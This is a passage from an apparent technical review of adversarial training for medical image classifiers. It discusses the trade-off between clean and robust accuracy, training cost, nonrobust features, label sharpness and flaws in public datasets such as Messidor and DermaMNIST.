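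Han and colleagues attribute the preserved accuracy to the layers for clean images, which adversarial training doesn't smooth. This implies that their clean AUCs were measured using those layers. If so, an attacker could probably still fool the network that produced them. Using the layers for adversarial images instead would restore the protection, but also the loss of clean accuracy.

A hospital can't avoid this by switching modes as needed, because it doesn't know which images have been attacked. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* raises this objection and finds that blending the two sets of layers only trades clean accuracy against robustness. A detector could choose the mode, but an attacker who fooled it would then face the undefended one. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) removes the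 need to switch by training with two sets of layers and then keeping only the set for attacked images.

Removing batch normalization can also avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, ordinary adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 16.8 points, from 76.1% to 59.3%. A version without normalization layers lost only 2.0 points and was more robust, with 23.6% accuracy under PGD compared with 13.6%. This is better evidence than dual batch normalization that a network can gain robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, because the same network produced both figures. But 23.6% is still low, and ImageNet results may not carry over to a dataset of a few hundred retinal images.

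Later evidence for dual batch normalization on medical images is discouraging. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, a team that included Han, found that it made their pathology networks no more robust than ordinary adversarial training did. Its clean AUC on kidney cancer was also lower, at 0.946 against 0.954 for ordinary adversarial training. The survey by Dong and colleagues still describes the method as improving robustness without any loss of clean accuracy.

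### Computing cost

Adversarial training also takes longer, though for datasets of this size the cost is small. Dong and colleagues timed one epoch on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and averaged over ten runs:

| Training | Messidor (seconds) | ISIC (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| PGD | 53.5 | 65.1 |
| TRADES | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| MART | 55.0 | 65.9 |
| MPAdvT | 54.7 | 65.5 |
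| HAT | 62.0 | 74.9 |

At 100 epochs, PGD training on Messidor takes about an hour and a half, compared with 27 minutes without a defence. HAT takes slightly longer and needs an undefended network first. The defences' training times differ too little to affect the choice between them.

A three- to fourfold increase is much less than the tenfold increase expected from the number of passes through the network. Loading and preparing the images probably accounts for most of the 16 seconds, and adversarial training doesn't repeat that work. When Dong and colleagues trained a network to outline skin lesions, which needs more computation per image, the time per epoch rose elevenfold, from 13.8 to 148.5 seconds. The increase for large backbones and high-resolution scans is likely to be closer to elevenfold. Tuning multiplies the training time again, because each value of β or the training ε that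 a team tries needs a new training run.

Single-step methods need less computation but are somewhat less robust. *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* (2025) compares several of them with slower methods on a ResNet-18. Sixty epochs of ten-step PGD training took 103 minutes, and TRADES took 111. A single-step method with a random start had 82.3% clean accuracy, compared with 80.2% for PGD training, but its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 3 points lower.

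Proper testing takes little computing time compared with training, so a team that can train a defended network can also test it. Dong and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to run AutoAttack on the Messidor images and 24 on ISIC. It can take longer on a defended network, because AutoAttack keeps working on every image it has not yet successfully attacked.

### Newer comparisons

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 add little reliable evidence on medical images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) treats lower clean performance as the usual result of adversarial training. The 2025 skin-lesion benchmark by Neethunath and colleagues can't be used to measure this loss, because the clean scores of its defended networks are among the numbers that look wrong.

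*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that, on skin images from ISIC 2020, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12%, reduced the success of attacks by 58% and took 1.8 times as long. Adding JPEG compression and filtering supposedly cut the loss of clean accuracy to 3%.

These numbers are weak evidence. The methods section describes an attack using Nightshade, which corrupts training images, whereas the defences are meant for images altered after training. Gerhart and Iyangar mention FGSM and PGD but give no ε for either, so the 58% means little. They also say the combined defence "preserved 89%" of the original clean accuracy, which would be a loss of 11%, not 3%. Accuracy may have fallen from 92% to 89%, but the paper has no table of results to check this against.

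The most careful recent comparison uses everyday photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust networks with undefended ones, because robustness rankings don't show how much defences reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the robust networks have clean accuracies of 50% to 84%, against 93.6% for the undefended reference. This gap of 10 to 44 points exaggerates the loss due to the defence, since the reference may also have a better architecture. *VanillaBench* therefore also compares each robust network with an undefended one of the same design, or a similar one if there is no exact match, and still finds a substantial loss. The Dong benchmark already matches networks by design, which is a good reason to prefer its small and noisy figures to a comparison with the most accurate undefended network.

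## Why does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in all 30 of Dong and colleagues' comparisons on the full Messidor and ISIC tasks, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the loss is inherent in the data, because the patterns that make a network most accurate are ones an attacker can reverse. Others think a network could be both accurate and robust, but that current training methods aren't good enough or there are too few training images. If they are right, more scans or a better method could reduce the loss; otherwise, a hospital has to choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

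### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sorts of feature:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

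Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time and predicts the label better than the strong feature. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by that much towards the wrong label. The average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The same attacker can't reverse the strong feature's sign, because that would take a change of more than 1.

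In a photograph of a mole, the strong feature might be an irregular outline, and the weak features might be thousands of faint patterns in the texture.

A classifier could try to combine both sorts of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on how well this can work. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 19, or 19%, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

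To see why, suppose the strong feature is right on 9,500 of 10,000 examples and wrong on 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it must get at least 400 of the 500 right. It can do this only by following the weak features at least 80% of the time when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker then reverses the weak features on every example, so they now disagree with the strong feature on the other 9,500. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time there, so it gets at most 1,900 right. If all 100 of its original errors were among the 500, it made none on the 9,500, so it always follows the features when they agree. After the attack they agree on the wrong label for the 500, and it gets all of those wrong.

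At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature. More training data doesn't help, because the proof covers every possible classifier. The limit depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If p were 1, a classifier could use that feature alone and always be right.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained real networks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 92.2% without a defence, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. At the largest budget, using clean images for half of each batch raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. We would expect these results from the artificial task, but they aren't strong evidence that photographs have the same structure, because a shortage of data could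 also make clean accuracy fall as the budget grows.

### Are there really useful features that an attacker can reverse?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the equivalent of the weak features in real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of

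y · f(x)

is above zero, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is a nonrobust feature if it is useful but the average falls below zero once an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image.

Nobody can list the features a deep network uses, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for them indirectly:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random.
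3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class, even though it still looks like its original class.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels, and test it on untouched images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and only the perturbation matches the label. Yet the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after training on the original images, and 87.9% on a subset of ImageNet, compared with 96.6%. It would have learned nothing useful if the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to disrupt one network.

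The perturbation might also shift the visible features slightly towards the target class. Another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment guarded against leakage by giving every class a fixed target, such as "cat" for all dogs. Learning from visible features then leads a network to wrong answers at test time, which lowers its accuracy. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

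Nonrobust features would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. During training, the attacker reverses these features, so the network learns to ignore them and loses whatever information they carried. Nonrobust features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar images probably learn similar features.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task with nonrobust features in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and robust classifier that ordinary training misses. Nonrobust features make a loss of accuracy unavoidable only if they carry information that the robust ones don't.

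*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use nonrobust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Removing a bug needn't reduce accuracy, because the bug has nothing to do with the label. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how much of a network's vulnerability comes from nonrobust features rather than bugs, and the relabelling experiment doesn't measure that.

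### The experiment on medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. PathMNIST has microscope images of tissue in nine classes, OctMNIST has cross-sectional retinal scans in four classes, and OrganSMNIST has CT slices of 11 organs. PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound) have two classes each.

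They trained a WRN-16-8, a Wide-ResNet with 16 layers, on images of 32 × 32 pixels. They started from random weights because pretrained weights could have carried over features from other images. They then attacked every training image that the network classified correctly, using 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, and labelled each attacked image with its random target class. They trained a new WRN-16-8 on these relabelled images. For each network, they tried up to 32 combinations of settings and used separate validation images to choose one. All the scores are balanced accuracies.

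The networks that had only nonrobust features to learn from scored well above chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where it would give 50%. Mouton and colleagues used random targets, so a little leakage from visible features is possible on PathMNIST. Leakage is less of a concern on PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, if the target was always the class the image didn't belong to. Every label would then be wrong, so a network that learned from the visible anatomy would score below 50%.

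For the reverse test, Mouton and colleagues trained networks with TRADES (β = 5, ε = 4/255), which discourages the use of nonrobust features. Clean balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. The loss across the five datasets ranged from 2 to 12 points. The undefended network always did best on clean images, followed by the TRADES network and then the network with only nonrobust features.

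The TRADES networks were also much more robust under AutoAttack at the same budget:

| Dataset | Clean balanced accuracy, TRADES (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 76.08 | 57.45 |
| OctMNIST | 72.60 | 59.00 |
| OrganSMNIST | 73.71 | 67.88 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.68 | 73.85 |
| BreastMNIST | 74.75 | 64.79 |

The undefended networks and those with only nonrobust features scored close to zero under the same attack. Part of the standard AutoAttack can't run on the two-class datasets, so those two figures may be a little high.

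PneumoniaMNIST stands out because the network with only nonrobust features comes within about two points of the TRADES network's clean score, while on PathMNIST it is 17 points behind. Patterns that an attacker can reverse are apparently almost as good a sign of pneumonia in these X-rays as patterns that survive an attack. Both kinds may carry much the same information, so dropping the reversible ones would not necessarily reduce accuracy much.

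Mouton and colleagues repeated the comparison at ε = 8/255. The TRADES networks lost slightly more clean accuracy. The networks with only nonrobust features did somewhat better on some datasets and worse on others, but remained well above chance.

These results make nonrobust features the best-supported explanation for the accuracy loss on medical images, because the same study shows that these features predict the diagnosis and that TRADES, which is designed to suppress them, lowers accuracy. The evidence that suppressing them causes the loss is still indirect. TRADES also changes how smoothly a network's output varies and how many images it needs, so some of the 12-point loss on PathMNIST may have other causes.

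Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate maps of the pixels that most affected each network's output, on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (pointing clearly to it). Ordinary adversarial training raised the average rating from 0.57 to 2.20 on chest X-rays and from 0.47 to 2.32 on lung CT, but only from 0.49 to 0.74 on knee MRI. The defended networks seem to rely more on what a radiologist would look at, which gives some further support to the idea that they stop using patterns people can't see.

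### Corrupted images

Mouton and colleagues also tested their networks on MedMNIST-C, a set of degraded copies of the MedMNIST test images. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) chose corruptions for each dataset that could plausibly happen in practice, rather than designing them to fool a particular network, and applied them at five levels of severity. The tissue images have blur, air bubbles, stain deposits, and changes of brightness, contrast and colour. The retinal scans have speckle noise, blur and low contrast. All the datasets also include JPEG compression and pixelation.

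Here the order reversed on most of the datasets:

| Dataset | Test images | Undefended (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Clean | 88.55 | 76.08 |
| PathMNIST | Corrupted | 24.89 | 45.78 |
| OctMNIST | Clean | 82.90 | 72.60 |
| OctMNIST | Corrupted | 27.72 | 60.90 |

On OctMNIST, where guessing would give 25% accuracy, corruption reduced the undefended network almost to chance, while the TRADES network lost only 12 percentage points. The networks with only nonrobust features mostly fell to just above chance.

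Whether nonrobust features help a hospital depends on its images. They help if the images come from the same scanner and protocol as the training set, but if many images are blurred or noisy, relying on those features could reduce accuracy by far more than the 10 to 12 points gained on clean images. On PathMNIST, TRADES loses 12.5 points on clean images and gains 20.9 on corrupted ones, so it is more accurate overall if more than about 37% of images are corrupted in this way. On OctMNIST, the figure is 24%. These shares are high for a well-run clinic, but they aren't absurd for one with old equipment, unlike the share of attacked images needed to justify a defence on Messidor.

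PneumoniaMNIST is the exception. The TRADES network was not the best there on corrupted images, and the network with only nonrobust features also did well. A likely explanation is that a feature can be easy for an attacker to reverse and yet hard for blur or noise to destroy, because an attacker chooses the most harmful direction for every pixel and random damage rarely matches that. The choice of corruptions is a less likely explanation. Almost half of those for chest X-rays change brightness, contrast or gamma (another adjustment of brightness), and adversarial training at four grey levels doesn't obviously protect against changes to the whole image. But TRADES helped on OrganSMNIST, which has the same list of corruptions.

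Adversarial training may not be the best way to prepare a network for corrupted images. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on corrupted images without any attacks. Its AUC on the corrupted test sets rose by 9.2 points on average over 12 datasets, and by 4.0 points when the types of corruption in training and testing differed. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training like this might shrink the advantage of their TRADES networks.

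They also list other limits. The corruptions are artificial, and images from another hospital would be a better test. They used only one type of convolutional network, small two-dimensional images, and classification tasks. The image size probably matters in particular. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, about a fiftieth as many as a 224 × 224 image, so an attacker has far fewer small changes to add up. Shrinking the image also removes much of the fine texture where nonrobust features might be. The robust accuracies in the table are therefore probably higher than the same method would achieve on full-size images, and the loss of clean accuracy could be different.

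### Are the classes too close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent. If an attacker can move each image by at most ε, and images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, the regions the attacker can reach never overlap. A classifier can then in principle label every region correctly, making it both accurate and robust.

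A classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose they are at least 2r apart, and a simple classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An image is at distance 0 from its own class, so it is classified correctly. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the answer doesn't change.

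They then measured the distances in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart under the ℓ∞ norm, or 54 grey levels. This is more than 2ε, which is 16 levels for the usual budget of eight. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance is 0.094, or 24 levels, after they removed three faulty images out of 73,257. Handwritten digits and the subset of ImageNet also met the condition, apart from a few duplicates with different labels and noisy images. The task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues fails it because its normal distributions have unlimited tails that overlap.

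This is a valid objection to treating the artificial task as a model of every dataset, but large ℓ∞ distances are weak evidence that a usable robust classifier exists. The ℓ∞ distance measures only the pixel that differs most, so one speck of dust can put two otherwise identical images more than 16 levels apart. Two X-rays of the same patient, taken a minute apart, would probably also differ by that much. The classifier in the proof also requires every possible image of each class, which no training set provides. An image can even be closer to another class than to the known examples of its own, a problem that *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls misalignment.

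*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier always exists, but no algorithm can reliably learn it from a reasonable amount of data. A simple algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate classifier by using one feature that always matches the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. The robust features also determine the label, but the rule could be any function of them. With 30 robust features that each take two values, there are about a billion combinations, and knowing the labels of some doesn't help predict the labels of the rest.

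None of the datasets that Yang and colleagues measured is medical. Medical images would probably pass the distance test too, for the reason just given, but their labels are a bigger problem. People decide which photographs show cats, and changes of eight grey levels don't fool them, so at least one accurate and robust classifier exists. That argument is weaker for moles, where a biopsy often decides the label and no dermatologist can always predict the result from a photograph. It is also weaker for grades of eye disease, where experts disagree on borderline cases. If two moles look the same and only one is a melanoma, no classifier can be right about both from visible features, although one might do better than a dermatologist by using patterns that nobody can see. Label sharpness, which measures how alike two images can be while carrying different labels, is therefore more informative about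 medical data than the smallest distance between classes.

Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on training methods that generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, it scored about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, with TRADES at β = 3, accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and the loss of clean accuracy relative to an undefended network shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, that loss shrank only from 8.3 to 7.4 points, which leaves most of it unexplained.

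### Are there too few images?

A network that overfits this badly may just need more images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task with two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre in d dimensions. They chose the spread of the clouds so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For a fixed budget ε, robust accuracy that high takes a number of examples proportional to

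ε² · √d

No learning method can succeed with fewer examples, apart from a factor that grows only as log d. With too few examples, robust accuracy is at most about 50%, which a classifier can get by always giving the same answer.

For a square greyscale image, √d is the width in pixels. In this model, going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 multiplies the number of images needed for robustness by seven, without changing the number needed for clean accuracy. This suggests that robustness will be harder to learn from high-resolution scans than from thumbnails, but the formula can't be used to calculate how many scans a hospital should collect, because it has an unknown constant and real images aren't clouds of random points. The requirement also depends on the type of image. When pixels are almost all black or white, as in handwritten digits, rounding them removes most of the extra need for data. X-rays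 contain many intermediate greys, so good results on digits are a poor guide to results on X-rays.

Schmidt and colleagues explain why robust accuracy is low but do not explain why clean accuracy falls. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how adding correctly labelled training examples can make a model less accurate on ordinary examples.

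A small version of their example has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome that is exactly 1 · x₁ + 0 · x₂. A model with no training data gives both measurements a weight of 0, the smallest that fits. After one training example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and an outcome of 1, the smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If x₂ has a variance of 10 across patients and x₁ has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. A second example with a different mix of x₁ and x₂ would determine both weights and remove the error.

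Adversarial training also adds attacked images with correct labels to the training data. One explanation for the lost accuracy is that a network with little data fits these extra examples in a way that makes it less accurate on other images, and that this effect fades as the data grows. In tests on CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy on unattacked images shrank as the number of labelled images rose.

Raghunathan and colleagues then tested robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images. An ordinary network first labels them, and the robust network trains on both sets. With 500,000 extra images, the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were:

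| Training | Clean accuracy, labelled images only (%) | Clean accuracy, with extra images (%) | Robust accuracy, labelled images only (%) | Robust accuracy, with extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.2 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 91.8 | 45.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 63.1 |

The fair comparison is with an undefended network that was also trained on the extra images. By that measure, the accuracy loss fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Training on ten times as many images as CIFAR-10 normally provides therefore removed about 40% of the loss. The rest could be due to useful but nonrobust features, or it could disappear with still more data.

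Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models more data at first widens the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that the result depends on the attacker's strength. As Raghunathan and colleagues summarise it, more data eventually closes the gap if the attacks are weak, but even unlimited data doesn't close it if the attacks are strong enough to change the true label.

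### What happens on small medical datasets?

The explanations lead to different predictions for a hospital with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled images. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy most when the dataset is this small. But in some experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the attacked images acted as extra data. It reduced clean accuracy only as the training set grew.

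Every defence lowered clean accuracy on the full Messidor task, which has 960 training images, but adversarial training with perturbations of four grey levels seemed to raise the clean AUC on about 8,000 chest X-rays. These results may be compatible, because attacked images can act as useful extra data only if the attack is weak enough to leave the signs of disease intact. An attack can probably hide a faint sign such as a microaneurysm more easily than an enlarged heart.

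Han and colleagues saw a larger loss of accuracy on knee MRI and lung CT than on the much bigger CheXpert dataset. This fits the view that a shortage of data causes the loss, but the type of image differed too. They ran a better test by cutting the CheXpert training set to 1,910 and 19,103 X-rays. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax, the network with ordinary adversarial training did about as well with 19,103 X-rays as with all 191,027. If a shortage of data were the main obstacle, the tenfold increase should have helped. With dual batch normalization, the AUC kept rising as data was added, though probably in the mode that isn't robust. The small test set could also have hidden a modest improvement with ordinary adversarial training.

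Even a large dataset can contain few positive cases of a particular disease. Only 2.4% of CheXpert's X-rays are positive for pneumonia, and both adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable on pneumonia than the undefended one. Han and colleagues suggest that the shortage of positive cases caused this.

The MedMNIST results show that tens of thousands of training images aren't always enough to eliminate the loss of accuracy. PathMNIST has about 90,000, more than almost any hospital could label, and it had the largest loss of the five datasets. OctMNIST has about 97,000 and lost 10 points. These results don't refute the argument that enough data would eliminate the loss, because a harder task may need more images.

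Adversarial training on very few images could also lower robust accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports this for training sets of 20 or 50 bird photographs, under attacks such as motion blur and lighting changes. With more images, adversarial training helped. On BreastMNIST, which has 546 training images, the TRADES network kept 64.79% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack, while the undefended network was near zero. A few hundred images therefore seem enough to gain some robustness to ordinary pixel attacks, at least at 32 × 32 pixels.

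PathMNIST would be a good dataset for distinguishing between these explanations. Researchers could train undefended and TRADES networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of its images, with several runs at each size, and plot how much TRADES lowers clean accuracy. A steadily shrinking loss would favour the sample-size argument, while a loss that levelled off well above zero would favour nonrobust features, although no finite dataset can rule out a further fall. Researchers could then hide the labels of some images and use those images for robust self-training, to test whether a hospital could get the same benefit from its unlabelled scans.

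## How does the choice of dataset change the result?

On Mouton and colleagues' five MedMNIST datasets, the same defence at the same budget lowered clean balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 points. Some of that variation comes from differences between the diseases, and the rest comes from how people assembled the datasets, including their choices of image size, the number of diagnoses and the share of healthy patients. These properties can make a robustness figure look much better or worse than it is.

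### The most-used public datasets

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Resolution (pixels) | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor | 1,200 retinal photographs | 4 grades | 1440 × 960 to 2304 × 1536 | Duplicates; experts often disagree with the grades |
| ISIC 2017 | 2,750 dermoscopic photographs | 3 | Varies | Other years of the same challenge share images with each other |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 chest X-rays | 14 labels, several per image | 1024 × 1024 | Software took the labels from written reports, with errors; many patients have several images |
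| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays | 14 labels, several per image | Varies | Labels also from software, some marked "uncertain" |
| Retinal OCT | About 109,000 cross-sectional scans | 4 | Varies | Near-identical scans of the same eye |
| PatchCamelyon | 327,680 patches of lymph-node tissue | 2 | 96 × 96 | Duplicates; only the centre of a patch counts towards its label |
| MedMNIST | 12 two-dimensional datasets of 780 to 236,386 images | 2 to 11, or 14 separate labels | 28 × 28 to 224 × 224 | Inherits its sources' flaws; the skin set shares lesions between training and test |

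Messidor is the smallest of these datasets apart from some of the MedMNIST sets. *Feedback on a Publicly Distributed Image Database* (Decencière, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports that three French eye departments took the photographs before 2007, 800 with the patient's pupils dilated and 400 without. The grades are based on lesion counts. A retina with no microaneurysms or haemorrhages is grade 0, and one with up to five microaneurysms and no haemorrhages is grade 1, so a single microaneurysm, a bulge a few pixels wide, can change the label.

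People also find that boundary hard. Seoud, Chelbi and Cheriet, in *Automatic Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Public Database*, cite two retina specialists who agreed with the official grade on 73.0% and 68.1% of the images. The second specialist recognised only 3 of the 153 grade 1 images and called 146 of them healthy. The dataset's maintainers have since published corrections. *2D alpha-shapes to quantify retinal microvasculature morphology* reports that 1,187 images remain after the removal of 13 duplicates. The number of grade 0 images rose from 546 to 547 even though the total fell, so at least one grade must also have changed.

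A more serious flaw is leakage, where the training and test sets contain images of the same patient or lesion. DermaMNIST, the skin dataset in MedMNIST, has 10,015 images of only 7,470 lesions, and its creators split it by image rather than by lesion. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found 641 lesions with images in both the training and the test set. At least 641 of the 2,005 test images, or 32%, therefore show a lesion that the network saw in training. Abhishek et al. have released a corrected version of the dataset. They also point out that 706 images appear in the training sets of all three ISIC segmentation challenges from 2016 to 2018, so anyone who trains on one year's images and tests on another's needs to check for overlap.

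Retinal OCT (optical coherence tomography) has a similar problem, because consecutive scans through one eye look almost the same. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) reports that careless splitting of three OCT datasets, including the one in the table, raised accuracy by 5% to 30%. *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images* (Kermany, 2018) states that its training and test sets contain different patients, but a researcher who pools the images and splits them again at random loses that separation. For ChestX-ray14, Dong and colleagues picked 8,000 of their 10,000 X-rays at random for training and do not mention separating them by patient.

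Leakage probably inflates robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy was higher on training images than on test images, by 16 points without an attack and about 50 points under attack. If 32% of the test images behaved exactly like training images, clean accuracy would rise by about 5 points and robust accuracy by 16. The real effect must be smaller, since two photographs of the same mole are not identical. Leakage would still make a defence look more effective than it is, but an undefended network would not gain in the same way because it has almost no robust accuracy to inflate.

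### Label sharpness

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, define label sharpness for two classes, labelled 0 and 1, as the largest value of

|y_j − y_k| / ‖x_j − x_k‖

over all pairs of images in a sample. The denominator is the ℓ2 distance between the two images. They estimate it from 1,000 images, half from each class.

Label sharpness is one divided by the ℓ2 distance between the two closest images with different labels. Two greyscale X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels that differ by 18 grey levels at every pixel are 18 × 224, or 4,032, apart. If one shows a disease and the other doesn't, the ratio of label difference to distance is 1 / 4,032, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Two photographs of the same size that differ by 45 levels at every pixel are 10,080 apart, and if one shows a cat and the other a lorry, the ratio is about 1 × 10⁻⁴. Pairs with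 the same label have a ratio of zero. Label sharpness is closely related to the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, but the ℓ2 norm counts every pixel, so a speck of dust affects it much less.

Konz and Mazurowski compared seven radiology datasets (MRI of the brain, breast and prostate, CT of the brain, and X-rays of the chest, the knee, and bones and joints) with four standard sets of everyday images (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST). Label sharpness was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the others. They report scaling pixels from 0 to 1, but on that scale two greyscale images of 224 × 224 pixels can be at most 224 apart, so label sharpness could not fall below 0.004. The figures make sense on a scale of 0 to 255. Label sharpness is higher for the medical datasets whichever scale they used.

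Some of the sharpness of medical datasets comes from how people label scans. In the breast MRI data, a slice with a tumour is positive, and a slice at least five slices away from any positive one is negative, so two slices a short distance apart in the same breast can have opposite labels. Because a single pair of images determines the measured sharpness, one mislabelled near-duplicate could also raise it a great deal.

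Why should this affect robustness? If a network's output changes by at most K per unit of distance, and its score for the right class exceeds the next by a margin M, an attacker has to move the image by at least

M / (√2 · K)

to change the answer. Konz and Mazurowski argue that, with enough training data, K approaches the label sharpness of the dataset. The network has to change its answer as abruptly as the labels do, which leaves a smaller guaranteed distance around each image. There are two gaps in this argument. The formula gives only a minimum, so a network may be more robust than it implies. And the claim about K covers distances between real images, whereas an attacked image is not one of those.

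Sharp labels also don't make robustness impossible. Two images that are 4,000 apart on the 0-to-255 scale must differ by at least 17 levels in at least one pixel, so they still pass Yang and colleagues' distance test for a perturbation budget of eight levels.

To test the link, they trained six networks (three ResNets and three from an older family called VGG) on 500 to 1,750 images from each dataset. They attacked them with FGSM and measured how much the loss rose. These are the correlations between that rise and label sharpness, from the lowest of the six networks to the highest:

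| Datasets | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.47 to 0.77 | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.18 to 0.58 |
| 7 medical | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.01 to 0.71 | −0.23 to 0.66 |
| 4 everyday | −0.39 to −0.24 | −0.42 to −0.36 | −0.66 to −0.43 |

Across all 11 datasets, sharper labels are associated with more damage, but the relationship reverses among the everyday datasets and depends on the network among the medical ones. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from the difference between the two groups, and radiology differs from everyday photographs in many other ways, including colour, texture and how well the networks learned the task. Damage was also measured as the rise in loss under FGSM, which is a weak attack, and a rise in loss does not necessarily mean a fall in accuracy. Label sharpness is a plausible reason why medical networks are fragile, but it is a poor predictor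 of which of two medical datasets will be harder to defend.

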